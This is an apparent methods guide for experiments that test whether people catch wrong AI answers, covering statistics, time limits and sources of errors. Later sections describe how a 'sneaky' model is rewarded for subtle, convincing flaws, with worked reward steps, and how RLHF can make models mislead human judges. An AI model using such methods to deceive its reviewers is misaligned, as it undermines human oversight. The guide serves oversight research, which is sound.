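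Kabir and colleagues' result is compatible with a large benefit of expertise and with none, because their test was too weak to distinguish the two. They collected only 56 pairs of ratings. Even if all of these had concerned wrong answers and had split evenly between familiar and unfamiliar topics, the miss rates would have had to differ by about 26 percentage points to be statistically significant. Participants could also skip questions on unfamiliar topics, which probably removed some of the least expert verdicts.

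### How averaging hides a format effect

Suppose an experimenter compares bare answers with answers that include reasoning steps. The numbers below are invented, and the p-values treat every verdict as independent:

| | Novices | Experts | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts per format | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Right with bare answers | 55 (55%) | 270 (90%) | 325 (81%) |
| Right with reasoning steps | 70 (70%) | 270 (90%) | 340 (85%) |
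| Difference | 15 points | 0 points | 3.75 points |
| p-value | 0.03 | 1 | 0.16 |

The steps help novices a great deal but do not help experts. Because experts give three quarters of the verdicts, the pooled difference shrinks to less than 4 points and is no longer significant. Readers of a paper that reported only the last column would see no clear evidence of a benefit. If the steps had also made the experts 5 points worse, the pooled difference would be exactly zero.

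If the sample were mostly novices, the pooled result would be significant, and a reader could just as easily make the opposite mistake and recommend the format to experts, who gain nothing from it.

### Testing whether the effect differs by expertise

A format-by-expertise interaction means that the format has a different effect on experts and novices. In the example it is the novices' gain minus the experts' gain, or 15 − 0 = 15 points. Its standard error combines the uncertainty in both gains and comes to about 7.2 points, which gives a p-value of 0.04. In a regression, the interaction is the last term:

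log-odds of a right verdict = a + b × format + c × expert + d × (format × expert)

Here "format" is 1 for reasoning steps and 0 for bare answers, and "expert" is 1 for experts and 0 for novices. The effect of showing reasoning steps is b for novices and b + d for experts, and the test is whether d could plausibly be zero.

Many papers instead test each group separately and compare the p-values. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) tested whether arrows on the X-ray helped doctors who also had a written diagnosis. The arrows raised accuracy by 5.66 points among doctors in internal and emergency medicine (p = 0.042) and by 3.41 points among radiologists (p = 0.120). Gaube and colleagues conclude that only the non-specialists benefited significantly.

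But the two gains differ by only 2.25 points. The reported p-values imply a 95% interval for that difference of about −5 to +9 points, with a p-value of roughly 0.5, so the arrows may well have helped both groups equally. Gaube and colleagues did not include an interaction between arrows and expertise in their regression. They acknowledge that their sample, which fell short of their target, may have been too small to detect small effects, especially differences between the two groups.

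A significant effect in only one group often arises by chance. If a format helps experts and novices equally and the experiment has a 50% chance of detecting the effect in each group, half of all such experiments will find a significant effect in exactly one group. Testing the interaction, which is the difference in the format's effect between the groups, avoids mistaking this result for a real difference but needs more data. With groups of equal size, detecting a 15-point interaction takes about twice as many verdicts per group as detecting a 15-point gain among novices alone.

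The X-ray study with the arrows is also limited because all the advice was right, so its "accuracy" is just the true acceptance rate. An experimenter needs to test the interaction on wrong answers as well as right ones.

The result can also depend on the scale. Suppose a format raises novices from 50% to 70% and experts from 90% to about 95%. In percentage points, the novices gain about four times as much. But the odds of a right verdict rise by the same factor in both groups, from 1 to 2.33 and from 9 to 21, so the regression above would find no interaction. Percentage points are usually better for deciding who should get a format, because they correspond to the number of mistakes avoided. It is best to choose the scale before seeing the data.

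Morrison and colleagues tested whether the fit of an AI's explanation affects experts and non-experts differently when they identify birds. The AI named six of each participant's twelve birds correctly and the other six incorrectly. It explained each answer with either a short description or three similar photographs, and half the time the explanation did not fit the species it had named. When the AI was right, the fit of the explanation mattered more to non-experts than to experts (p = 0.05 for descriptions and 0.03 for photographs). Non-experts who saw photographs named 49% of all birds correctly when the photographs fitted the AI's answer and 37% when they did not.

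A persuasive format can mislead even experts. When the AI named the wrong species, experts who had started with the right answer kept it 57% of the time if the photographs clashed with the AI's answer, but only 29% of the time if all three photographs showed the species the AI had named.

Morrison and colleagues found no significant interaction when the AI was wrong, but they could hardly have detected one with so little data. The analysis covers only cases where the person's first answer was right. Non-experts in the description group gave just 21 right first answers out of 336, and the AI was wrong in only some of those cases. The regression gave an interaction coefficient of −13.33 with a p-value of 0.98. A coefficient that large with a p-value that high usually means that one of the groups had no successes, so the regression can't estimate the effect.

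### Novices who are too weak

When judges know too little, their scores may not measure whether a format helps them spot errors. The same non-experts scored 49% when the explanations fitted, while copying the AI's answer every time would have earned them 50%. They could score on a bird that the AI got wrong only by naming the right species, which they could rarely do. Even a format that made them suspicious of every wrong answer would therefore barely have raised their scores. Asking them only to accept or reject the AI's answer would have removed this problem.

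Other judges don't know enough about the subject to follow the support in any format. Palod and colleagues write that for such people "every explanation is equally opaque".

A pilot can show whether novices are too weak for the experiment if it includes a format that ought to help them. For example, an expert could write a short note for each wrong answer explaining the exact error, and one for each right answer confirming the hardest step. If novices do no better with these notes than with bare answers, the experimenter should recruit people with more background or choose easier questions. If they do much better, a later finding of no difference between the AI's formats is much more informative, because these judges have shown that they can use good support.

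## Time limits

An experimenter can recruit people who know enough to settle a question but give them too little time, instead of recruiting people who lack the knowledge. The time limit simulates overseeing a very capable AI system, whose output may be too long or intricate for anyone to check in full.

Short time limits make capable judges less accurate. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) created *QuALITY*, the reading test used in many of the debate experiments. On half of the questions, most workers with a 45-second limit chose a wrong answer. When three other people read each text without a limit, their majority answer was right 93.5% of the time.

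### Hurried judges and unable judges

Judges who are short of time may need a different format from judges who lack background knowledge. A hurried judge skims and would do better with another minute, but someone who has never studied algebra can't follow an algebraic proof even in an hour. Highlighting the decisive line helps a judge who would understand it but might not reach it in time. A judge who doesn't know the terms benefits from having each one explained, but the explanations slow down a hurried expert. An experiment with hurried experts could therefore favor a format that is useless to people who lack the background knowledge.

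At a single time limit, the two kinds of judge can look the same. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, describes the usual relation between time and accuracy. Accuracy stays at chance for a moment, climbs quickly, and then levels off at a ceiling. With two possible verdicts, the curve is:

accuracy = 50% + (ceiling − 50%) × (1 − e^(−(t − s) ÷ r))

Here t is the time allowed, s is the time judges need before they do better than chance, and r sets how slowly accuracy climbs after that. Suppose two invented judges both have s = 15 seconds. The more able judge has a ceiling of 95% but climbs slowly (r = 80), while the less able judge has a ceiling of 65% but climbs quickly (r = 10). At 45 seconds both score 64%. At three minutes the more able judge scores 89% and the less able one 65%.

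The ceiling therefore shows which kind of weakness the judges have. *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off* (Tijmstra and Bolsinova, 2018) explains that beyond some point on an untimed test, working more slowly brings no notable gain. An experimenter can estimate that point by letting some judges work without a limit.

### The 45-second study

Kirchner and colleagues set a time limit for the human participants in their 2024 study of grade-school math solutions. They compared solutions from three sources: a starting model, the same model after training that rewarded only right final answers, and a "helpful" model from successive rounds of checkability training, which also rewarded convincing a small verifier model.

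For each problem, the experimenters took at most one right and one wrong solution from each version of the model, and left out problems that had only right or only wrong solutions. They randomly assigned the solutions to 75 contractors, so that each person saw a balanced mix of right and wrong ones from every version. The contractors had 45 seconds per solution and could not use scratch paper or a calculator. They worked for at most four hours and were not told whether their verdicts were right. The experimenters collected 15,983 judgments, a little over 200 per person.

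The contractors could reliably tell the starting model's right solutions from its wrong ones. As the model was trained for right answers alone, the contractors became less accurate and slower, especially on problems that the model often got wrong. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports "nearly twice as many errors". When the model was trained for checkability, the contractors became more accurate and faster from round to round. By the end, the helpful model's solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's and right more often, though not as often as those of the model trained only for right answers.

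Kirchner and colleagues excluded four contractors whose accuracy they couldn't distinguish from chance. This probably did little harm. People who guess score about 50% on every format, so keeping four of them among 75 would have shrunk each difference between formats by about 5%.

The labels are a bigger problem, because the instructions asked contractors to judge whether the whole solution was valid, but the experimenters labeled a solution right if its final answer was right. A contractor who rejected nonsensical reasoning that ended in the right number followed the instructions but was counted as wrong, so some of the recorded errors may have been good judgments. This matters most for the model trained only to get right answers, because its later solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was correct.

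The paper also reports that, as training went on, people became worse at judging deceptive solutions that a "sneaky" version of the model had learned to write. This result comes from an earlier pilot with only 10 contractors, who had one minute per solution. They saw the rounds of training in order over about a month, so they always judged later rounds at later dates. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning or fatigue affected the data. Fatigue could have produced the whole decline, while learning would more likely have hidden part of a real one. Showing the rounds in shuffled order would have removed the problem.

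### How much a judge can read in 45 seconds

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that rate, a person can read about 180 words in 45 seconds, with no time left to check anything. The sample task that Kirchner and colleagues print, about the combined weight of a frog, a beetle and some other animals, has about 270 words including the question, so reading it once takes about 68 seconds.

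People can't make up the difference by reading faster. Brysbaert found no evidence that readers have distinct reading speeds, apart from the switch from reading to scanning. Kirchner and colleagues expected this and told their contractors that they might not have time to read everything.

One measure of time pressure, given in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is:

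time pressure = (time required − time available) ÷ time required

This fraction shows how a limit can create a format effect out of length alone. Suppose that every wrong solution has one wrong line, which is equally likely to be anywhere. Judges read from the top at four words a second, catch the error whenever they reach it, and accept the solution if time runs out first. Leaving aside the time needed for the question, a 45-second limit then gives these results:

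| Length of solution | Time required | Time pressure | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 words | 30 seconds | none | 0% |
| 180 words | 45 seconds | 0% | 0% |
| 270 words | 68 seconds | 33% | 33% |
| 360 words | 90 seconds | 50% | 50% |

All four solutions are equally clear, and a judge with two minutes would catch every error in all of them.

The same thing may have happened in the 45-second study. The model trained only for right answers began to solve each problem in several ways, so its solutions grew longer and stranger. Contractors may have done worse because they couldn't follow the reasoning or because they didn't have time to finish reading it. A second group with three minutes per solution would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

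An equal limit for every format is the right choice if reviewers will really have 45 seconds per answer, because a longer answer will then leave them less time for checking. If the question is whether a format is clear, judges need enough time to read the longest version. A possible compromise is a limit that grows with length, such as the reading time plus 30 seconds for checking, but this gives judges extra time on the longer format that reviewers might not have in actual use.

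### What hurry does to people with AI advice

When hurried judges see the AI's answer first, they mostly accept whatever they haven't checked, though time pressure could in principle make them more suspicious and lead them to reject it.

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a class, with an AI prediction on the screen. Each person did blocks of trials with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, in random order. In 8 of the 36 trials, the experimenters had reversed a correct AI prediction. The false acceptance rate, the share of these reversed predictions that people agreed with, fell from 52% at 10 seconds to 33% at 25.

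On the other 28 trials, disagreement stayed near 10% at every limit. The AI's overall accuracy of 58.3% implies that seven of those predictions were also wrong. Extra time apparently helped people catch errors they knew enough to recognize, but there is no sign that it helped with the rest.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, compared two ways of presenting advice. Participants chose medicines for imaginary aliens by following a set of rules. Some saw the AI's recommendation and a short explanation at once, while others had to give their own answer first. Half of the 316 participants also saw timers, including one that counted down a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle but didn't cut anyone off. "Faulty" advice in the table means a wrong medicine or one that was only second best:

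| | Agreed with faulty advice | Seconds per puzzle | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer first, no timers | 41% | 76 | 0.77 |
| AI answer first, timers | 59% | 41 | 0.74 |
| Own answer first, no timers | 36% | 79 | 0.79 |
| Own answer first, timers | 44% | 55 | 0.76 |

When the AI's answer came first, the timers raised agreement with faulty advice by 18 points but lowered the average score by only 0.03. Most of the advice was good, so the scores of people who relied on it more dropped little on average. A study that reported only scores would have missed the rise in agreement with faulty advice.

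Swaroop and colleagues found significant differences between the ways of presenting advice only under time pressure, and conclude that pressure changes which way is preferable. Timers raised agreement with faulty advice by 18 points in one group and 8 in the other. This is weak evidence for their conclusion, because chance could explain the 10-point difference. The published standard errors give it a margin of error of about 17 points either way.

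Other experiments found that people rely on AI more when they are hurried. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 participants estimated tumor cell percentages, and the weight they gave to AI advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, where 1 means adopting the advice completely. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier report of what appears to be the same experiment, shows that their confidence hardly changed, at 3.65 out of 5 without time pressure and 3.63 with it, so asking judges how sure they are may not reveal that a time limit has affected them. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), time pressure made people less accurate and worse at telling when to follow AI advice. *Offloading Score* (2026) used the known effect of time pressure on reliance to test a new measure of reliance on AI, with limits of one and four hours on coding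 tasks.

An exception is a set of experiments by Cao and colleagues, described by Swaroop and colleagues, in which people with little time usually relied on the AI less. They gave their own answer first, then had a short time to revise it after seeing the AI's. Perhaps people short of time keep whatever answer they already have. In an accept-or-reject experiment, that is normally the AI's answer, so a short limit will tend to raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

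### Choosing the limits

An experimenter can find sensible time limits by first running a pilot without any. Judges from the same pool check the same kinds of answers in every format, and the experimenter records how long they take. Heitz advises choosing limits that cover slightly more than the range of these times. Very short limits make people guess, and very long ones have no effect. For example, if most judges in the pilot took between 40 and 160 seconds, the experimenter could reasonably set limits of 30, 80 and 180 seconds and give another group no limit. Rastogi and colleagues used a pilot like this to choose their limits of 10 to 25 seconds.

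Testing several limits guards against a result that holds at only one of them. The accuracies below are invented and come from the formula above. The short summary has a ceiling of 75%, which judges reach quickly, and the full reasoning has a ceiling of 92%, which takes much longer:

| Time allowed | Short summary | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 71% | 59% |
| 90 seconds | 75% | 77% |
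| 3 minutes | 75% | 89% |
| 6 minutes | 75% | 92% |

An experimenter who tested only a 45-second limit would recommend the summary, and one who tested only a three-minute limit would recommend the full reasoning. Plotting accuracy against time for each format shows where the curves cross. Heitz says three time limits are enough to describe such a curve, though many laboratory studies use five to eight. Time pressure can shift the criterion as well as sensitivity, so it helps to plot the true and false acceptance rates separately.

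Giving each judge a single time limit is safer than having every judge work under every limit, though it requires more people. If judges do work under every limit, Heitz recommends random order so that practice doesn't favor the later limits. But random order can't prevent people from continuing to hurry after a short limit. In their first experiment, Swaroop and colleagues alternated blocks with and without timers for each of 159 participants. Once people had worked with a timer, they stayed fast after it disappeared. In that experiment, timers raised agreement with faulty advice by 5 points when the AI's answer came first (p = 0.13), compared with 18 in the second experiment, where each person worked under one condition throughout.

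Time limits also favor faster judges. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* reports signs that scores on timed reasoning tests reflect processing speed as well as reasoning ability. A format could therefore look easier to check because its judges read faster, unless the experimenter assigns people to formats at random or shows each person every format under the same limit.

A time limit can be a maximum or a fixed viewing time. With a maximum, judges may stop early, and a persuasive format may lead them to stop sooner. Rastogi and colleagues used a fixed time and prevented people from moving on until it was up. This equalizes viewing time, but people can still make up their minds early and wait.

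### When time runs out

Some judges will fail to answer in time, and the treatment of these timeouts can decide which format wins. Suppose judges see 100 wrong answers in each of two formats:

| | Short format | Long format |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 70 | 50 |
| Accepted | 30 | 20 |
| Timed out | 0 | 30 |
| False acceptance rate, timeouts dropped | 30% | 29% |
| False acceptance rate, timeouts counted as acceptances | 30% | 50% |
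| False acceptance rate, timeouts counted as rejections | 30% | 20% |

According to Tijmstra and Bolsinova, the usual ways to handle missing answers in ability testing include dropping them and counting them as incorrect. In a checkability experiment, dropping missing verdicts is risky because judges are most likely to run out of time on the answers that are hardest to check. The best rule depends on the intended use. A timeout works like a rejection if a company would hold back every answer its reviewers didn't finish checking, and like an acceptance if it would send the answer out anyway. The experimenter should choose the rule before seeing the data and report the number of timeouts for each format, separately for right and wrong answers.

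Kirchner and colleagues told contractors to make their best guess when time was nearly up. This gives a verdict for nearly every item, but mixes guesses with completed checks. Asking contractors whether they finished checking each item would help separate the two.

Comparing accuracy with that of an untimed group is a much better way to tell whether a time limit was generous than counting timeouts. Test designers have long used rules of thumb such as requiring that 80% of candidates reach the last question, according to *Methods for Measuring Speededness*, but people can meet a deadline by checking less. The best strategy is to settle for less evidence as the deadline approaches, according to *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* (Karşılar, Simen and colleagues, 2014). In *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans*, 21 people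 judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. A deadline of 1.4 seconds cut their accuracy from 86.8% to 77.8%, although the median participant missed it on only 0.14% of trials.

### Using time as the outcome

If judges get nearly everything right in every format, the experimenter can compare formats by time instead of accuracy. This means removing the time limit, asking judges to be accurate, and measuring how long they take. A format that lets judges reach the same verdicts in half the time is valuable.

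Time is useful only alongside the two error rates, because the fastest way to judge an answer is to accept it unread. In the timed groups of the alien experiment, people who saw the AI's answer first took 41 seconds per puzzle, or about 88 puzzles an hour, compared with 65 for people who answered first themselves. The two groups had similar average scores, but those who saw the AI's answer first agreed with faulty advice 59% of the time, compared with 44% for the others. Whether the extra speed is worth it depends on how much harm a false acceptance does.

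Average judging times should include wrong verdicts. Kirchner and colleagues reported times only for solutions that contractors labeled correctly, which can make a worse format look faster. Suppose half the solutions are easy and take 20 seconds to judge, and half are hard and take 40. If judges get both kinds right with format A, their average time is 30 seconds. If they take just as long with format B but get all the hard ones wrong, the average for correct verdicts alone is 20 seconds.

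An experimenter can also set a target accuracy and measure the time judges need per item to reach it. *Neither measurement error nor speed–accuracy trade-offs* describes an attention test that shortened the deadline whenever a person got at least 15 of 16 trials right, and lengthened it otherwise. The final deadline was the person's score. This method takes many trials, so it suits brief checks, such as whether a quotation supports a claim, better than checking long solutions.

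Timing has to start at a comparable moment in every format. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations appeared word by word, and timing started only when the last word was on the screen. For people who saw a bare prediction, timing started as soon as it appeared. Those with an explanation could read most of it before timing began, so the recorded times understate how much time the explanations added. Starting the clock when the first word appears would include that reading time.

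## Where the wrong answers come from

The false acceptance rate depends heavily on which wrong answers the judges see. Judges who reliably spot a misplaced decimal point may still accept a false assumption, so an experimenter who uses only misplaced decimal points will overrate the format. There are three ways to get wrong answers:

| Kind | How the experimenter gets them | What they test | Likely bias in the false acceptance rate |
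|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Collects mistakes a model made unprompted | Checking in ordinary use of that model | Too low if the collection holds only mistakes that people noticed |
| Planted | Inserts an error into a right answer | Whether judges find a known error | Either way, depending on the size of the errors |
| Adversarial | Writes wrong answers to convince, or trains a model to do so | Soundness | Higher than in ordinary use, but too low if an odd style gives the answers away |

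### What natural errors leave untested

Natural errors are the obvious choice for estimating how many of a model's ordinary mistakes will get past reviewers. They don't test soundness, because they leave out the wrong answers that a model trained to deceive the judges would write.

Suppose an AI supports its answers with quotations (the numbers here are invented). Judges catch 95% of the wrong answers that rest on made-up quotations, because they can search the source, but only 30% of those that rest on real quotations taken out of context. If 80% of the model's natural errors involve made-up quotations and 20% involve real ones, the false acceptance rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 70% = 18%. A model trained to deceive these judges would use only real quotations taken out of context, which would raise the rate to 70%.

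Natural errors can still be hard to spot. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets of correct and flawed solutions, with expert notes on the errors. The medical dataset contains GPT-4's own answers to 319 exam questions, selected so that 80% of the answers were wrong. A clinician who judged these answers accepted 92% of the correct ones and 56% of the wrong ones.

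Those percentages leave out 97 questions on which neither of two clinicians chose the answer in the official key. The key may be wrong on some of them, in which case a judge who accepts the AI's "wrong" answer has made no mistake. Such questions tend to end up in collections of hard natural errors, because a faulty key makes a good answer look like an error.

### Natural and inserted bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, compared natural and planted bugs in Python code while training CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that points out bugs. The natural bugs came from ChatGPT answers that a reviewer had already marked down for a clear problem. For the planted bugs, contractors edited ChatGPT's code and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. The researchers also asked the contractors to check that an AI critic missed each planted bug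 in at least one of three attempts.

The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch. This doesn't show that inserted bugs are harder to catch in general, because the natural set included only bugs that a person had already caught, and the contractors had tried to make the inserted ones hard to find. A fairer comparison would use natural bugs that were found without relying on a person to notice them, such as those in programs that fail an automatic test.

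People probably miss many natural errors. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second reviewer who saw the critique rated the answer substantially lower in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers rated only 6% of the flawless-rated answers that low. The gap overstates the number of missed errors, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged and reviewers may accept a critique that describes a nonexistent problem. Still, an experimenter who relies on one reviewer's labels will probably count some wrong answers as right.

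Human judges who practice on planted errors might also narrow their search to similar errors. This happened to CriticGPT, which learned mostly from inserted bugs and came to ignore many types of error that were rare among them.

### How to plant an error

Recchia and colleagues started one of their sets with 187 expert solutions to mathematics and science problems. GPT-4 inserted an error into each solution and named the faulty step, and the researchers then checked and corrected the results. They kept only 95, because in the others the original solution was faulty or too brief to verify, or the model's error was unsuitable. Four of the 95 corrupted solutions still ended in the right answer, so labeling solutions by their final answer would have counted these four as right.

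For 198 questions from GPQA, the graduate-level science test, experts rewrote GPT-4's flawed drafts to make them more deceptive. They were told to write errors that could fool a non-expert with a calculator and time to search the web, and to give each solution one clear first error. The second requirement gives planted errors an advantage over most natural ones. Because the experimenter knows where the error is, they can ask judges to name the faulty step and distinguish those who found it from those who rejected the solution on a hunch.

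The size of the errors can largely determine the result. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve experts rated 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores from 1 to 5, each with a written reason. The researchers had planted errors by moving some of these scores by at least two points. Experts rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as a catch, so a neutral 3 counted as a miss. They caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the scores that were about right.

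| Distance from the AI's real score | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |

The 44% therefore depends on the mix of errors the researchers chose as well as on the experts' ability. It would have been about 29% with only two-point errors and about 55% with only four-point errors.

Dong and colleagues altered 34 scores but kept only 26 for the analysis. They dropped errors on which the experts had no clear consensus and errors that a viewer couldn't recognize without outside knowledge. Dropping these is sensible if the aim is to see whether experts pay attention, but it makes the catch rate higher than it would be in ordinary use. One of the videos places DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. The AI detected the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, so they would probably also have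 missed an AI error on that point.

The analysis of catches and false alarms left out the study's six natural errors, which were unaltered scores more than one point off. Six is too few for a reliable estimate, but reporting the results for them would have allowed a rough check on whether experts treat planted and natural errors alike.

The rest of the answer has to be consistent with the error, whatever its size. If an experimenter changes a score from 4 to 1 but leaves a favorable written reason beside it, judges can spot the mismatch without checking anything.

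### Training a model to deceive

An experimenter can train a model to write adversarial answers. The "sneaky" model that Kirchner and colleagues used was the same language model as their helpful one, with an added instruction to introduce a subtle flaw that changes the answer. Training then rewarded the flaws that worked:

1. The model writes a batch of solutions to one math problem in its sneaky role.
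2. A smaller verifier model scores how convincing each solution is.
3. The training program subtracts the batch's average from each score, so that a positive number means "more convincing than average".
4. A solution that is no more convincing than average earns −1, whether it is right or wrong.
5. A more convincing solution earns its adjusted score if the final answer is wrong, and loses the same amount if the answer is right.
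6. The program adjusts the model to make highly rewarded solutions more likely.

Here is the calculation for four solutions to the bathroom floor problem, where the right answer is 50 square feet. The verifier's scores are invented, and their average is 0.5:

| Sneaky solution | Final answer | Verifier's score | Score minus average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converts 120 inches to 12 feet | 60 (wrong) | 1.8 | 1.3 | +1.3 |
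| Makes no error | 50 (right) | 1.2 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| Leaves the width in inches | 600 (wrong) | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1 |
| Gives the number of tiles | 200 (wrong) | −1.2 | −1.7 | −1 |

The error that looks most like a correct step gets the highest reward. The two clumsy errors score lower than the honest solution because the reward depends more on being convincing than on being wrong. After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on data that included the new deceptive solutions, then trained the sneaky model against the improved verifier.

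Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones tended to have a single subtle flaw. One late solution divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, and so gives the answer as four gallons of paint instead of three. But another solution from the same round convinced the small verifier despite stating that November has 11 days, which would hardly convince a person. An experimenter who uses answers trained to fool a model therefore needs to pilot them with people before treating them as adversarial for human judges.

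People judged sneaky solutions only in the flawed pilot. In the main 45-second study, the wrong solutions were the models' own mistakes. The helpful model's training had penalized it for mistakes that the verifier scored highly, so its remaining mistakes may have been unusually easy to spot. The main study is good evidence that people could check that model's ordinary output, but it didn't test whether they would catch solutions written to deceive them.

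### When style gives the answer away

If a helpful model writes most of the right answers and a deceptive model writes most of the wrong ones, judges may be able to tell them apart by style without finding any errors. Kirchner and colleagues tested for this by training a very small classifier to identify which role had written a solution. They measured how often the classifier ranked a random helpful solution above a random deceptive one, which would be 50% of the time by guessing. The figure was close to 100% by the end of the first round but stayed near 50% in the last.

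Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that gave the sneaky model the same fixed penalty for every right answer, however convincing. With this reward, the two styles remained easy to tell apart throughout, and the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool. They suspect that the verifier was learning to recognize the style instead of the errors.

Human judges could do the same if they find out after each verdict whether they were right. Without feedback they can't learn which style goes with errors, but a strange style may still make them suspicious.

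Human editing can also reveal which solutions are wrong. In the GPQA set, GPT-4 drafted both the right and the flawed solutions, which removes one difference between them. But the experts changed 165 of the 198 flawed drafts and only 45 of the 191 right ones that the researchers kept. A judge familiar with GPT-4's prose might notice which solutions a person had edited. Asking the experts to make an equal number of harmless edits to the right solutions would hide this clue.

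Testing for such clues with a small classifier takes little compute. McAleese and colleagues trained models of several sizes to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code, and the small ones did poorly. The small models' results matter most, because a large model may succeed by finding the actual bug rather than a clue.

### Wrong answers from training for approval

Training can make a model's wrong answers more convincing even if nobody intends it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce output that people rate highly. Because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, training usually uses a reward model that predicts them.

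The researchers trained small language models on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a QuALITY reading question and argued for its choice. They trained one version with a reward model based on human verdicts about the same kind of question, and another with a reward model based on general preferences between chatbot replies. In the second task, the model wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because a pilot had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

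People then judged the output from before and after training. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups rated their confidence that the output was right, and a rating above 50% counted as acceptance. The pay rule discouraged them from answering "not sure".

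| Task and training signal | False acceptance rate before | False acceptance rate after | All verdicts wrong, before | All verdicts wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Judges' approval rates rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, although the models had barely become more accurate. Wen and colleagues computed the false acceptance rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Otherwise, the rate could have risen just because the trained model was failing on different questions.

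The judges put in at least as much effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540). The trained model's code was more tangled, with fewer separate functions, so judges had to rely on tests they wrote themselves, and some wrong programs passed all of them. In the reading task, the model supported wrong answers with invented statistics or with real passages that didn't prove the point.

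As a control, the researchers also trained models on whether their answers were correct. These models became more accurate and misled people far less often. In the reading task, though, the models' explanations were so unconvincing that judges often chose "not sure", which counted as a rejection. Part of the lower false acceptance rate therefore came from weak arguments rather than from judges finding errors.

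### The dispute over the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll argue that faults in the training produced much of this effect. They found that the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the stories average about 5,000. GPT-4o classified the shortened story as too short to settle the question in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models received none of the story. The model being trained usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't identify it, so the model could learn little besides how to sound right.

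Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the reading task with general preferences. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model that could read longer texts, and had it argue before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original it had stayed at about 50%. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to have depended on more than the missing text.

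The original paper's first author replied that the reward model lacked the story because the human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues hadn't seen all of it either. The critics also report the authors' view that limited information is part of a realistic setup. The critics answer that Khan and colleagues' judges had other ways to check an argument, and that the original paper never mentions these choices. That last point is slightly overstated, since an appendix table lists one reward model's inputs, which don't include the story. But the reply is a weak defense of the training as standard practice, because developers normally try to give a model the text it has to answer questions about, and the judges in Wen and colleagues' own study could read the passage.

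Chandna, Fluri and Carroll did not repeat the human study or rerun the other reading version or the programming task. They found that the programming task's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary feedback training teaches models to mislead people, but it doesn't change the human verdicts. People who had the passage in front of them accepted many more wrong answers from the trained model, whatever made it persuasive. An experimenter who wants adversarial answers could copy the faulty setup on purpose, by training a model for approval while withholding the information it needs to be right.

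### Which questions to keep

If the right answers in an experiment come from easy questions and the wrong ones from hard questions, judges can score well by rejecting anything that looks hard. Kirchner and colleagues prevented this by dropping problems that had only right or only wrong solutions. This removed about a third of their problems, even though they had sampled 128 solutions for each.

The filter has a cost. A problem that a model gets wrong every time may involve a misconception that it defends fluently, and such errors never reach the judges. The filter also keeps different problems for different models. A better model makes fewer mistakes, and mostly on harder problems, where people may find errors harder to see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges accept 20% of wrong answers to easy questions and 50% of wrong answers to hard ones, whatever the format:

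| | Format A, weaker model | Format B, stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to easy questions | 60 | 10 |
| Wrong answers to hard questions | 40 | 40 |
| False acceptance rate | 32% | 44% |

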